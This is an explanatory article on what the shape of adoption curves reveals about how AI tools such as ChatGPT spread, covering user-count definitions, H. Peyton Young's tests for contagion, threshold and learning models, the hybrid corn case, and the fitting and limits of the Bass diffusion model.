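# What the shape of adoption curves reveals about how AI tools spread

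## What an adoption curve records and how AI tools reach their users

An adoption curve plots the number of people or firms that have taken up a new tool, or their share of some group, against time. Economists, sociologists and marketing researchers have drawn such curves for hybrid corn, washing machines and video recorders. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, they have drawn many for AI tools, as have AI companies, pollsters and payment firms.

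The height of an adoption curve shows the number of users so far. Researchers study its shape to try to learn why the tool spread. Many interpret a slow rise that steepens and then levels off as a sign that users recruited one another, and a sudden jump as a sign of an outside push, such as a news story or an employer's order to use the tool. The difference matters for forecasting because growth through recommendation can continue without outside help, while growth through an order may stop once everyone under the order has complied. The reliability of these interpretations depends first on what the curve counts.

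### Adopters, active users and intensity of use

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) described adoption as "a decision to use and implement a new idea" and observed that researchers had paid more attention to that decision than to what people did afterwards. Analysts of AI tools don't observe the decision directly, so they count as adoption some sign of it, such as a new account, a first message, a payment or a "yes" to a survey question.

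Cumulative adopters are all the people who have ever left such a trace. Their number is a stock, an amount at a given moment, and it can never fall, because a person who tried the tool once and gave up stays in the total. The number of new adopters per month is the flow, the rate at which the stock grows. When the flow peaks, the cumulative curve reaches its inflection point, where its growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. Active users are the people who used the tool within a stated period, usually a week or a month. Their number rises with newcomers and returning users and falls when people stop using the tool. Intensity of use is how much each active user does with the tool, measured in messages, minutes or another unit. Multiplying intensity by the number of active users gives total use.

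These measures can diverge widely. Suppose half of a chatbot's active users in each month quit before the next and never come back, while those who stay send more and more messages.

| Month | New adopters | Cumulative adopters | Active users | Messages per active user | Total messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 10 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,000 | 800 | 10 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 600 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 12 | 12,000 |
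| 4 | 300 | 1,900 | 800 | 20 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 2,000 | 500 | 40 | 20,000 |

Cumulative adopters follow a small S-curve that inflects around month three. Active users climb to 1,000 and then fall by half, while total messages rise in a straight line. In the same week, the company could announce 2,000 adopters and record traffic while a journalist reported a sharp fall in active users, and both would be correct.

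Older research on the spread of technology could often ignore the difference between people who had ever adopted a technology and people who still used it. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, called adoption "an absorbing state" because people rarely go back to the old technology after paying most of the cost of the new one upfront, which they cannot recover. But opening a free chatbot account takes little effort, so many people with no lasting need for the tool open one, and people who pay for a monthly subscription can decide each month whether to quit. The cumulative number of people who have adopted an AI tool can therefore be much higher than the number who still use it.

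The length of the period matters too. For its regional figures, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts a user as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. Someone who uses ChatGPT once every two weeks would always count as a monthly user but would count as a weekly user only about half the time. If that person starts using it every few days, the weekly count goes up even though ChatGPT has no new users.

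People seem to use AI tools more intensively as they gain experience. In a sample of accounts that OpenAI drew from late 2025 and early 2026, users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start. The sample left out accounts that sent nothing in their first 28 days, so it describes only people who began using the tool soon after signing up.

Real series for a single product diverge much as the made-up ones do. Between November 2024 and November 2025, visits to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5-fold while its weekly users grew about threefold, according to *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. This is probably because many people moved to the phone app, which the web-traffic estimates miss. The web series alone would have made the spread look much slower.

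Adoption is more ambiguous for firms, because a company can count as an adopter when it has one subscription that three people use. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT inside companies, warns that adoption is "only the beginning of deployment" and should not be equated with immediate gains in productivity.

### The S-curve

The S-curve became the standard picture of adoption largely through Rogers, whose book, first published in 1962, combined findings from farming, medicine, education and other fields into one account of how innovations spread. He knew of 405 publications on the subject then and 3,085 by 1983. Economists had found the same shape in the spread of hybrid corn and of innovations in the coal, steel, brewing and railway industries.

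Rogers argues that the curve steepens because people watch each other. A review of the 1995 edition, *Diffusion of Innovations, by Everett Rogers (1995)*, places the start of rapid adoption at about 10 to 25% of a group having adopted. But the running total forms an S whenever most people adopt around some middle date and fewer adopt much earlier or much later, whatever led them to adopt.

### Five routes to an AI tool

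In the fifth edition of *Diffusion of innovations*, Rogers (2003) used "diffusion" for both planned and spontaneous spread. AI tools have spread in both ways, often at the same time.

Publicity reaches people who don't know any other users. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became world news in the last week of January 2025, when investors were alarmed by how cheaply it appeared to have built a strong model. In the same days, its chatbot rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Probably few of the Americans who downloaded it had a friend who already used it. Some of the coverage was about the chart position itself, so the downloads also led to more publicity.

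Word of mouth spreads a tool through its existing users, as when an accountant watches a colleague draft a letter with ChatGPT and opens an account that evening. A poll of US adults that Epoch AI ran with the polling firm Blue Rose Research suggests there is plenty of room for this at work. Of the respondents who had used AI in the past week, 36% had used it to help with their work, but only about 18% said that their job gave them access to a chatbot, and another 18% were unsure. Many workers apparently found AI without their employer's help. The poll can't show whether colleagues led them to it, since people who had read about ChatGPT in a newspaper would give the same answers.

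An employer can also order people to use a tool. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that opened an internal AI assistant to its non-production staff on March 1, 2025. By the end of that month, 14.8% had tried it. On March 31, the chief executive's office told about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and a fine for repeated ones. The share who had ever used the assistant reached 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. There is no comparison group because the order covered everyone at once, but a jump that large right after the order is hard to attribute to anything else.

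The case also shows how much a share depends on its denominator. The company employs around 9,000 people, and the June figure would be about a third if it were measured against all of them. First use is also a poor guide to what people did next. While the 200-query target was in force, 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. When some branches later halved the target, monthly queries fell by 30% relative to the average, but first-time use rose briefly.

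Bundling puts AI into products people already use. Google added an "AI mode" to its search engine, and Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Meta has claimed 1 billion monthly users for the assistant, but Epoch AI doubts that anyone can tell how many of them meant to use it and how many triggered it once by accident. Epoch AI's US poll found Meta AI far behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, though Meta is stronger in other countries. People counted as adopters of a bundled tool may never have chosen to use it.

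Some people know about a tool but do not use it until it becomes good enough, or cheap enough, to be worth the trouble. Price is easier to observe than quality. OpenAI offers ChatGPT free and also sells a low-cost plan called Go. It reports that weekly users have grown fastest, relative to July 2023, in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, schooling and life expectancy. OpenAI mentions the cheap plans alongside this growth but does not test whether they caused it. A country that starts with very few users can also have a high growth rate after adding a modest number of users.

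One person may follow several of these routes. She might read about a chatbot, see her brother use it, and finally try it when it appears in her email program. Even when someone follows only one route, much of the detail is lost when a researcher fits a standard model. The Bass model, a 1969 equation that marketing researchers often fit to adoption curves, has one coefficient for word of mouth and one for external influence, meaning anything that causes adoption regardless of how many people have already adopted. A newspaper story and a boss's order both count as external influence, though they call for quite different forecasts.

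### From a curve to a cause and a forecast

To forecast from an adoption curve, an analyst measures a series, such as weekly users, and judges its shape. They then fit a model to it, infer a cause from the model, and extend the curve on the assumption that the cause will keep operating. Any of these steps can fail, and an early mistake carries through to the forecast.

An adoption curve can mislead when its data leave out part of the use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans. It excludes Codex, the company's coding tool, and the versions of ChatGPT for enterprises and schools, and OpenAI warns that the result understates use at work and in education. A worker who moves from a personal account to one her employer pays for would drop out of the data, perhaps just as she begins to use ChatGPT more.

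The shape of an adoption curve can mislead when the data are noisy and cover a short period. ChatGPT gained roughly 50 million weekly users a month in the first part of 2025. In December, Epoch AI saw signs that growth had slowed slightly since August, but said it was too soon to tell noise from a lasting change. The slowdown could have been read as an inflection point, yet Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports 1.2 billion active users after a gain of 200 million in two months. That is about twice the earlier monthly pace if the two counts define "active" the same way.

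Fitted curves can also match adoption data poorly. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits a logistic curve to nine yearly figures for AI adoption, covering 2017 to 2025, from McKinsey's surveys of companies. A logistic curve is a symmetrical S with the formula L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, t₀ the inflection point and k the steepness. The fit gives k = 0.25 and an R² of 0.70, so the curve accounts for 70% of the variation in the data. That is poor for a curve with three adjustable parameters and only nine data points, and the paper acknowledges that company adoption did not follow a clean S in those years.

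It treats 0.25 as a lower bound, since the surveys cover every kind of machine learning and analytics, and uses 0.85 for AI agents in the region it predicts will adopt them first. A logistic curve takes about 4.4/k years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which is roughly 18 years at k = 0.25 and roughly 5 at k = 0.85.

Even a good fit doesn't show why people adopted the technology. Dearing's short introduction to the field, *Diffusion of innovations*, attributes the S shape to respected people who talk about an innovation and let others see them use it. Hall and Khan describe two leading explanations, either of which produces an S on its own. In one, people learn about the technology from their neighbours. In the other, people don't influence each other. They value the technology differently, its cost holds steady or falls, and each person adopts it once its value to them exceeds the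 cost.

Finally, the forecast assumes that the ceiling is fixed. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for scoring firms' progress with AI, argues that new capabilities keep raising the ceiling, so forecasts from a single logistic curve with a fixed limit will be too low. It instead adds three overlapping logistic curves, one each for older machine learning, generative and agentic AI, and autonomous AI. But the three ceilings still sum to the same maximum of 10, so a fourth wave of capabilities would make the new forecast too low for the same reason.

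## What curve each way of spreading should produce

Two S-curves can look alike but speed up and slow down at different points. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, a 2007 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2009, the economist H. Peyton Young asks how much those differences reveal about why people adopt. Young compares four explanations for why some people adopt later than others. People may adopt independently, each after some delay. They may also adopt because they meet an adopter, because enough other people have adopted, or because other people's results have convinced them.

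Earlier models mostly assumed that people were all alike, or that their differences followed one convenient formula. Young lets people differ in almost any way and looks for features of the curve that each explanation predicts whatever the mix. If real data lack such a feature, that is evidence against the explanation, because an unusual population can't account for its absence.

F is the share of the population that has adopted, a number between 0 and 1. F′ is the flow of new adopters. F″ is the rate at which that flow changes, positive while adoption speeds up and negative while it slows. All four models assume that nobody quits, so F measures cumulative adopters, and a count of active users can't be used in its place.

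### Independent adoption with a delay

People often hear of something useful and take weeks to act on it. Young calls this inertia. If every non-adopter adopts at the same rate λ, then

F′ = λ(1 − F).

Here λ is the hazard rate. The solution, F = 1 − e^(−λt), is a concave curve that rises fastest on the first day, when the most people have yet to adopt.

A mixture of eager and reluctant people does not produce an S-curve if each person's chance of adopting stays the same from month to month, because new adoptions fall from the start. Suppose half of 1,000 people are eager and half are reluctant, and that each month 20% of the remaining eager people adopt and 2% of the remaining reluctant ones do. About 110 people adopt in the first month, 90 in the second and 74 in the third.

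The same thing happens with any mixture of eager and reluctant people. The flow of new adopters equals the number of non-adopters times their average hazard rate. The number of non-adopters shrinks with every adoption, and their average hazard rate can't rise, because eager people tend to adopt sooner and leave a more reluctant pool. So if adoption ever speeds up, inertia can't be the only cause.

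The argument holds only if each person's λ stays fixed and everyone's delay starts at the same time. If a company opens a chatbot in one country after another, total adoption can speed up at each opening even though everyone decides alone. A falling price or a better product can also raise λ over time.

### Contagion

In Young's contagion model, people adopt after contact with an adopter or through external influence. The equation is

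F′ = (λF + γ)(1 − F),

where λ now measures word of mouth and γ external influence. If everyone is alike, this is the Bass model, with λ as its q and γ as its p.

To find the mark that contagion leaves on a curve, divide the flow by F(1 − F). The result is the relative hazard rate, or the hazard rate per unit of existing adoption:

F′/[F(1 − F)] = λ + γ/F.

As F rises, γ/F shrinks and the ratio falls towards λ. Young's first proposition is that the ratio keeps falling when λ and γ vary from person to person, whatever their joint distribution, as long as outside sources reach someone.

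The proof shows that the average hazard rate among non-adopters, divided by F, never rises. It treats two effects separately. With F held fixed, the average changes only because people leave the pool of non-adopters. Each person has a hazard rate of λF + γ, with their own λ and γ, and those with the highest rates leave fastest. The average among those who remain therefore falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates, or stays constant if everyone has the same rate. When F rises, the part of the hazard that comes from other adopters grows in proportion to F, so dividing by F cancels the growth. The part that comes from outside sources doesn't grow, so dividing by a larger F makes it smaller.

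Contagion can't make an adoption curve speed up after half the population has adopted. The flow of new adopters is the relative hazard rate multiplied by F(1 − F), which is largest when F is one half. Beyond that point both factors fall, so the flow falls too.

"Half the population" depends on which population is counted. An analyst can safely use a denominator that is too large, because Young's proposition allows for people who will never adopt, whose λ and γ are both zero. But a denominator that is too small makes 1 − F too small and inflates the ratio late in the series, which can make real contagion look impossible.

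A weaker version of the test doesn't require knowing the size of the eventual market. The percentage growth of total adopters, F′/F, is the relative hazard rate times 1 − F. Both fall under contagion, so percentage growth must fall from the start. If a company's total number of people who have ever signed up grows by 5% one month, 7% the next and 9% the month after, contagion at constant rates didn't produce that growth.

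Young illustrates how little the eye can tell with a pair of S-curves. One is a Bass curve with λ = 0.75 and γ = 0.0025. The other follows F′ = F^1.2 (1 − F), starting from F = 0.01, a formula that marketing researchers proposed in the early 1980s. The Bass curve reaches 10% at time 4.7, half at 7.6 and 90% at 10.5. The other curve reaches the same levels at 4.8, 7.7 and 10.1. With ordinary data nobody would tell them apart by looking. Their relative hazard rates have little in common:

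| Share adopted (F) | Bass curve | Other curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The right-hand column rises throughout, so no contagion process of Young's kind can generate that curve, no matter how much the people in it vary. The curve's inflection point is at 54.5% adoption, compared with 49.8% for the Bass curve. That difference would be easy to miss in a survey, and an analyst who didn't know the exact ceiling couldn't use it. The columns differ most at the very beginning, when few people have adopted and the data are usually poorest.

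### Social thresholds

Some people will use a new tool only when it has become normal around them. In the threshold model, which Young takes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each person adopts once the share of adopters reaches a personal minimum, regardless of how well the tool has worked for those adopters.

Let G(F) be the share of people whose threshold is F or lower. Then G(F) − F is the share who are ready to adopt and haven't yet got round to it. If they act at rate λ,

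F′ = λ[G(F) − F].

Adoption starts only if some people have a threshold of zero, and it continues only while there are enough adopters to persuade more people. Suppose 5% of a workforce will use a chatbot without seeing anyone else use it. Another 4% will join once 5% have, and another 1% once 9% have. The other 90% are waiting until at least 15% have joined. Adoption goes from 5% to 9% to 10% and stops there, though the other 90% might have joined if a few more colleagues had gone first. In the model, this is the first point where G(F) = F.

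The speed of the curve depends on how closely the thresholds are packed. Writing g for their density, Young shows that

F″/F′ = λ[g(F) − 1].

When adoption rises by one point, g(F) points of people become ready to adopt and join the queue, while the one point who just adopted leave it. The queue therefore lengthens and the flow of new adopters grows if g(F) is above 1, and the queue shortens if g(F) is below 1.

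Most groups probably have few people with very low thresholds and more with somewhat higher ones, so g rises at first. F″/F′, the percentage rate at which the flow of new adopters grows or shrinks, then rises too. The curve therefore either slows from the start or speeds up faster than exponentially, with the flow growing by a larger percentage each month. Young's second proposition extends this result to people who also differ in how promptly they act. Contagion normally produces a different start, in which the flow's percentage growth rate holds steady or falls.

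Two of Young's examples show how much the curve depends on people's thresholds. In both, about 16% of people adopt even if no one else has. When the remaining thresholds are widely spread around 50%, the curve is concave and levels off at half the population. When they cluster around 10%, growth is faster than exponential until 10% have adopted, and nearly everyone eventually adopts. Adoption could also speed up after the half-way point, which contagion doesn't allow, if many thresholds fell between 50% and 70%.

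### Social learning

A more cautious person may ignore how many colleagues use a tool and ask whether it has helped them. Young models this with a standard account of how a rational person revises an estimate. In the model, the innovation has the same average benefit for everyone, but people don't know how large it is. They differ in what using it would cost them, in their first guess about the benefit, in how stubbornly they hold to that guess, and in how many other people's results they hear about.

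Suppose a tool is worth 10 a month, and using it would cost one employee 6 a month, including her time. She first guesses that it is worth only 4, and she gives that guess as much weight as ten observed results. After five reports averaging 10, her estimate rises to (10 × 4 + 5 × 10)/15 = 6, which is just enough for her to adopt. Someone with a lower first guess, firmer beliefs, higher costs or fewer contacts would adopt only after other users had accumulated more experience.

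Young folds all of these differences into a single threshold for each person. It is a threshold for accumulated experience, which is the area under the adoption curve so far. A hundred adopters with three months' use behind them have generated as much experience as three hundred with one month's. The equation has the same form as before:

F′ = λ[G(R) − F], where R is the sum of F over all past time.

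Replacing F with R inside G changes the start of the curve. A few optimists are ready to adopt on the first day, but they act with some delay, so the rate at which they adopt falls as fewer of them remain, just as it would under inertia. Meanwhile, there is little new evidence because there are few users and none has used the tool for long. Adoption must therefore slow at first, whatever the distribution of thresholds. Once experience has built up, it may persuade many people, and if their thresholds become more densely packed at that point, growth is faster than exponential. Under Young's third proposition, the pattern to look for is a slow start followed by a surge.

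The learning and threshold models also differ in what happens after adoption pauses. If adoption stops at 10% in the threshold model, it can resume only with a push from outside the group. In the learning model, the 10% keep using the tool and producing evidence every month, so growth can resume without an outside push.

Young notes that evidence may arrive in batches, as it does for farmers who see one harvest a year, and that adoption then need not start slowly. Young also notes that people may discount old evidence. If they discount it heavily, the learning model behaves much like the threshold model, because only recent use counts. That could matter for AI tools, whose users have good reason to disregard what a colleague found with a model released a year ago.

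### Running the tests by hand

The table shows which features each model can produce. "No" means the model can't produce the feature, so finding it in clean data rules the model out as the sole explanation. "Yes" means only that the model can produce it.

| Feature of the series | Inertia | Contagion | Thresholds | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New adopters per month rise at some point | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
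| They rise from the very start | No | Yes | Yes | No, unless evidence comes in batches |
| They rise from the start, by a shrinking percentage | No | Yes | No, if thresholds become denser from zero upwards | No, with the same exception |
| They still rise after half the population has adopted | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The relative hazard rate rises | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Percentage growth of total adopters rises | No | No | Yes | Yes |

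The relative hazard rate, F′/[F(1 − F)], is the slope of ln[F/(1 − F)], the logarithm of the odds that a randomly chosen person has adopted. To calculate it from monthly data, it is enough to subtract the previous month's log-odds from the current month's.

Here is an invented firm with 1,000 staff, all of whom got access to an AI assistant on the same day.

| Month | Total adopters | New adopters | New adopters ÷ previous month's | Log-odds | Change in log-odds |
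|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | – | −3.18 | – |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 0.75 | −2.59 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 95 | 25 | 0.83 | −2.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 130 | 35 | 1.40 | −1.90 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 185 | 55 | 1.57 | −1.48 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 275 | 90 | 1.64 | −0.97 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 420 | 145 | 1.61 | −0.32 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 600 | 180 | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 740 | 140 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 830 | 90 | 0.64 | 1.59 | 0.54 |

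Inertia cannot explain the rise in new adopters in month 4. Contagion is harder to rule out, because the curve is S-shaped and the number of new adopters peaks in month 8, as the total passes 500, which is where contagion would put the inflection point. But under contagion the last column should fall every month, and it climbs from 0.33 to 0.73. The test that needs no denominator gives the same result, since total adopters grew by 36% in month 3 and by 53% in month 7.

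This firm's adoption curve fits both the threshold model and the learning model. The number of new adopters each month shrinks in months 2 and 3 and then surges, as the learning model requires. The threshold model can produce the same pattern if few people have thresholds near zero and many have thresholds a little higher. Adoption that sped up from the start could have fit the threshold model but not the learning model.

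The slow start is weak evidence because it rests on a drop from 40 new adopters to 25. A launch-week email to all staff could have caused that drop by prompting a few people to join earlier than they otherwise would have. The rise in the last column is stronger evidence because it continues for five months and involves hundreds of people. But managers could have contributed to that rise by praising the assistant a little more each month. In that case γ would have risen steadily, and the contagion model would no longer have constant rates. Young's tests distinguish between processes that run on their own, and none of the four models covers an employer's order that takes effect on a set date.

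### Hybrid corn

Young (2009) applied the tests to the spread of hybrid seed corn in two Iowa farming communities, using a 1943 study by the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*. Hybrid corn left the experimental stage in about 1927, and practically every Iowa farmer was using it a little over ten years later. But Ryan and Gross report that some farmers were using it at least ten years before others. Their adoption dates came from farmers' memories.

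The farmers' curve accelerated in a way that social learning can produce but inertia and contagion cannot. The working paper had already made a related point about the economist Zvi Griliches's study of hybrid corn, which found very strong acceleration in the early years. That fast start is consistent with learning, though it would normally count against it, because farmers see results only once a year and so get their evidence in batches. The interviews also suggest social learning. Most farmers had first heard of the seed from salesmen, but it was mainly neighbours who persuaded them to try it.

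State figures allow a rough check. Hybrid seed covered 0.7% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1933, passed 10% in 1936 and gained another 21.2 percentage points in 1937 (Sutch 2008, *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*). Unless the 1936 figure was already above about 16%, the log-odds rose faster in 1937 than they had on average over the previous three years, an acceleration that contagion can't produce.

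But Iowa also had a severe drought in 1936, its second in three years. In many parts of the state hybrids yielded about twice as much as the other corn on the same farm, and demand for the seed surged almost overnight. Until then, in Sutch's account, there had been no clear economic case for buying it. At Depression prices, hybrid seed cost about $3 an acre and corn sold for 32 cents a bushel, so a farmer needed roughly nine extra bushels an acre to break even. Official field trials gave him reason to expect four to six. Sutch credits the early adoptions largely to promotion by the seed companies and by the US Department of Agriculture, whose secretary, Henry A. Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company. The department's 1936 yearbook featured the new corn, and Sutch doubts that anyone can separate the yearbook's effect from the drought's.

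This weakens the inference from the curve but doesn't quite overturn it. The drought was an outside shock, and the surge followed it. But the drought also gave farmers unusually persuasive evidence, which they could see for themselves in the next field, and the model describes just this kind of learning from neighbours' results. The company had also tried to create such learning. Its salesmen typically offered one farmer on each lane free seed for half his land, hoping the neighbours would notice the difference. A curve can't separate this kind of persuasion from advertising, because here the advertising worked through the neighbours.

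### What the tests leave out

Young describes the method as a way to judge how plausible an explanation is when only the total curve is available. It is not an identification strategy and can't replace data on individuals. The four models also don't cover every possibility. Young sets aside models in which a falling price drives adoption, because the curve's shape then depends on the price's path as well as on differences among people, and almost any rising curve becomes possible.

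The mathematics also assumes a large population whose members meet at random, but real people see the same colleagues every day. Suppose a firm has two offices, with one employee who moves between them. Contagion spreads through the first office, almost stops when everyone there has adopted, then reaches the second office and speeds up again. The relative hazard rate for the whole firm falls nearly to zero and then climbs, although every adoption came from simple contact. Young's first proposition doesn't hold in such a case, and the test would wrongly reject contagion. Young leaves fixed networks to later work and notes that their dynamics depend on the network's layout.

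A rising relative hazard rate can also mislead when several simple contagions affect one another's spread. *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement* (Hébert-Dufresne, 2019) shows that the result looks the same as a process in which people need repeated encouragement from different sources. For example, an AI chatbot and an AI note-taker might each spread by ordinary contact, with users of one more open to trying the other. The chatbot's curve could then accelerate as if people had thresholds, even though nobody in the firm had one.

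Noise may be the worst problem with real data. The tests depend on how fast a curve is bending, and small monthly errors become large ones when an analyst takes differences of differences. In *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026) applied Young's tests to home solar panels in Catalonia, which had about 100,000 installations by May 2024. They could reject inertia as the sole cause, since the curve sped up about as often as it slowed. For contagion, the trend in the relative hazard rate was indistinguishable from zero, so the data fitted a falling, constant or rising rate, although Young's proposition forbids a rising one. The ratio F″/F′, which should rise steadily early on if thresholds are at work, kept changing sign.

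Callau-Boix and colleagues take the erratic ratio as a sign that thresholds were probably not the main cause. That seems too strong, since the noise that made the contagion test inconclusive could easily have hidden a steady rise. A dozen survey figures on AI use at work are unlikely to settle the question if 100,000 dated installations in an official register can't.

Researchers can better tell these models apart when they know who is connected to whom. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) uses Twitter's follower network to classify how individual users came to move to another platform. Its rules correspond closely to three of Young's models. Under simple contagion, a user's chance of moving on a given day is 1 − (1 − β)^m, where m is the number of accounts they follow that have already moved and β is the influence of each one. Under a threshold rule, a user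 moves once a certain share of those accounts has moved. Under spontaneous adoption, the chance is the same every day, regardless of who else has left. The rules predict different timing for each user even where they produce the same total curve. The study concludes that simple contagion drove the migration, a claim that could be tested because the network data include m, which adoption curves don't show.

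## How the Bass model is fitted and what its numbers mean

Young used adoption curves to check whether word of mouth could have produced them. Analysts who fit the Bass model assume that it did, together with external influence, and estimate how strong each was. The marketing researcher Frank Bass devised the model to forecast sales of consumer durables such as colour televisions. Its equation is Young's contagion model for a population in which everyone is alike:

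F′ = (p + qF)(1 − F).

F now means the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, whereas Young used it for the share of the whole population. F therefore always ends at 1, and the number of adopters at time t is mF(t), where m is the final number of adopters. The hazard rate, p + qF, starts at p and rises as people adopt.

### The shape of the curve

If nobody has adopted at launch, the solution is

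F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)).

Differentiating the equation shows when adoption speeds up:

F″ = F′(q − p − 2qF).

At launch F is zero, so F″ has the same sign as q − p. If q is larger than p, adoption speeds up at first and follows an S-curve. Otherwise the curve is concave. On an S-curve, the flow of new adopters peaks at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), when F = (q − p)/2q, which is always below one half.

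A 1990 meta-analysis of 213 applications, mostly to consumer durables, found averages of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, which textbooks still quote. With those values, the adoption rate rises from about 3% of eventual adopters per year at launch to a peak of about 11% per year after about 6.2 years, when 46% of them have adopted.

Both coefficients are rates, so they depend on the unit of time. The same curve measured in months has p = 0.0025 and q = 0.032, and comparing that q with the annual 0.38 would wrongly suggest that word of mouth was weak. The curve's shape depends only on the ratio q/p, so doubling both coefficients halves the time to every milestone without changing the shape.

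In the textbook case, where q is about 13 times p, the model attributes a share of (p/q) ln(1 + q/p), or about 21% of all adopters, to external influence. It attributes the rest to word of mouth, which is only about four times as many people because word of mouth is weak in the early years, when there are few adopters to spread it. This split relies on the assumption that word of mouth is at work, and the same curve can also arise without it, as the next section explains.

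### Three ways to estimate p, q and m

*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Bass-type models, describes three standard ways to estimate the coefficients from a series of counts, such as new customers per year.

Bass used ordinary least squares, the regression method that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Writing S for the number of adopters so far, mF, turns the Bass equation into a quadratic:

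S′ = pm + (q − p)S − (q/m)S².

The analyst regresses each year's new adopters on the total at the end of the previous year and on the square of that total. This gives three coefficients, a, b and c, which estimate pm, q − p and −q/m. The ceiling m is the positive solution of a + bm + cm² = 0, and then p = a/m and q = −cm.

With the textbook averages and a ceiling of 100, a = 3, b = 0.35 and c = −0.0038. When 10 people have adopted, the first two terms predict 6.5 new adopters a year and the squared term subtracts 0.38. The estimate of the ceiling depends on that small subtraction, because adoption would grow without limit if c were zero. A 6% error in the counts can hide it, and if errors make c positive, the regression gives no ceiling. By the peak, the squared term subtracts 8 from 19, which is much easier to detect.

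Ordinary least squares has other faults. The total and its square rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. The regression also predicts a whole year's adoption from the total at the start, although people who adopt in January can persuade others by June. Langrené and colleagues cite a 1983 finding that the method tends to underestimate q.

Many researchers prefer nonlinear least squares, which fits the solution F(t) directly. Langrené and colleagues write it as a fit to cumulative totals, but the more usual version fits the new adopters in each period, m[F(t) − F(t−1)]. The usual version is better because an unusually good January stays in every later cumulative total, so the errors in successive totals are correlated and almost any smooth rising curve appears to fit them well.

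Nonlinear least squares also needs starting guesses, and the software may settle on values that fit better than similar ones but aren't the best overall. Some researchers therefore use genetic algorithms, which combine and randomly alter many candidate sets of values and keep the best. A better search doesn't help, though, when very different values fit the data about equally well.

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the p, q and m that make the observed counts most probable. It treats each person's adoption date as an independent random draw, so it allows only for chance in individual timing. That kind of chance would typically move a monthly count of 100,000 new chatbot users by only about 300, but a news story could move it by tens of thousands. The method therefore gives standard errors far too small for large markets, and its estimates can settle on wrong values if the assumed probabilities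 are wrong.

A Bass model fitted to early data can forecast poorly. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted one by nonlinear least squares and used it to predict installations in later quarters. The predictions missed by 47% on average, compared with 16% for the study's best model, which represents the choices of individual households. The paper attributes the Bass model's errors to the data, which had not yet formed an S-curve. If time in the model is measured in quarters, as it was in the forecasts, the fitted values of p = 0.0005 and q = 0.046 imply that new adoptions would peak about 24 years after the start.

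### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

While S is small compared with m, the squared term in the quadratic is negligible, leaving

S′ ≈ pm + (q − p)S.

The early curve therefore depends on only two quantities, pm and q − p, but the analyst has to estimate p, q and m. Different values of the three that give the same pm and q − p produce nearly the same early curve. For example, a market with m = 100, p = 0.01 and q = 0.41 and another with m = 200, p = 0.005 and q = 0.405 both have pm = 1 and q − p = 0.40. The last column of the table drops the squared term, so adoption has no ceiling.

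| Year | Adopters, m = 100 | Adopters, m = 200 | Adopters, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.04 | 3.05 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| 8 | 40 | 48 | 59 |
| 10 | 61 | 84 | 134 |

At year 4 the two markets differ by about 2%, and a change in how a company counts its users could easily have a larger effect than that. The smaller market peaks after 8.8 years and the larger after 10.7. An analyst with data only up to year 4 might choose either ceiling, or none, and that choice would determine the forecast for year 10. The early data also leave p uncertain by a factor of two, but they constrain q much better, since it is 0.41 in one market and 0.405 in the other.

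Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) quantify this difficulty in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*. They treat each adoption as a random event and calculate how precisely anyone could estimate the ceiling m after n adoptions, even knowing q and the product pm exactly. For any unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average, the squared error as a fraction of m² is at least on the order of m²/n³. The analyst must therefore wait for roughly m^(2/3) adoptions, which is 10,000, or 1%, in a market of a million people. Their calculation implies a standard error of at least 170% of the ceiling at that point, and at least about 5% once 100,000 people have adopted.

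When nearly all adoption comes from word of mouth, reaching m^(2/3) adopters takes about two-thirds of the time to the peak. Growth is then close to exponential, so there are very few adopters for most of the wait. This share of the time to the peak is smaller when external influence is strong, and it shrinks towards zero as the market grows if p is a fixed fraction of q. For a heavily publicised product with hundreds of millions of potential users, like ChatGPT, the theoretical limit may not apply for long.

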